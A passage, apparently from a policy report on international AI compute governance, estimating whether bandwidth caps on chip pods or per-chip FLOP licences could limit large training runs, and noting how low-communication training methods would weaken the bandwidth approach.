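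By a rough calculation, limiting a pod's connection to 100 megabits a second would leave plenty of room for text but make ordinary training between pods far too slow. At the rate that Zuo and colleagues measured on Huawei's chips, a pod of 100 chips would produce about 194,000 tokens a second, which takes about 6 megabits a second at four bytes per token. Ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model has to exchange 810 gigabytes at every step, which would take 18 hours at 100 megabits a second.

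The same limit would be much less effective against the methods that volunteers already use. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an exchange for the larger model would shrink to about 11 gigabytes and take 15 minutes. Pods could train on their own for hours between exchanges, which would be less efficient, but a determined developer could probably accept that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes its argument for the case where pods exchange full gradients, which low-communication methods are designed to avoid. A much lower speed limit would block more training but would also start to interfere with services that handle images and video.

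*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes limiting how much computation each chip can do, rather than limiting its connections. The owner would receive a licence for a set number of FLOP and need a new one when it ran out. This could work even for chips with no internet connection. On the assumptions in the MIRI draft, an H100 would use up a licence for 10²¹ FLOP in about 12 days. A thousand chips with these licences could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the regulator would still have to count each developer's licences, though it would have issued them all itself.

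Neither restriction would apply to chips without the necessary hardware or software. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that manufacturers could adapt existing chips in one to two years, but only if governments already know where the chips are.
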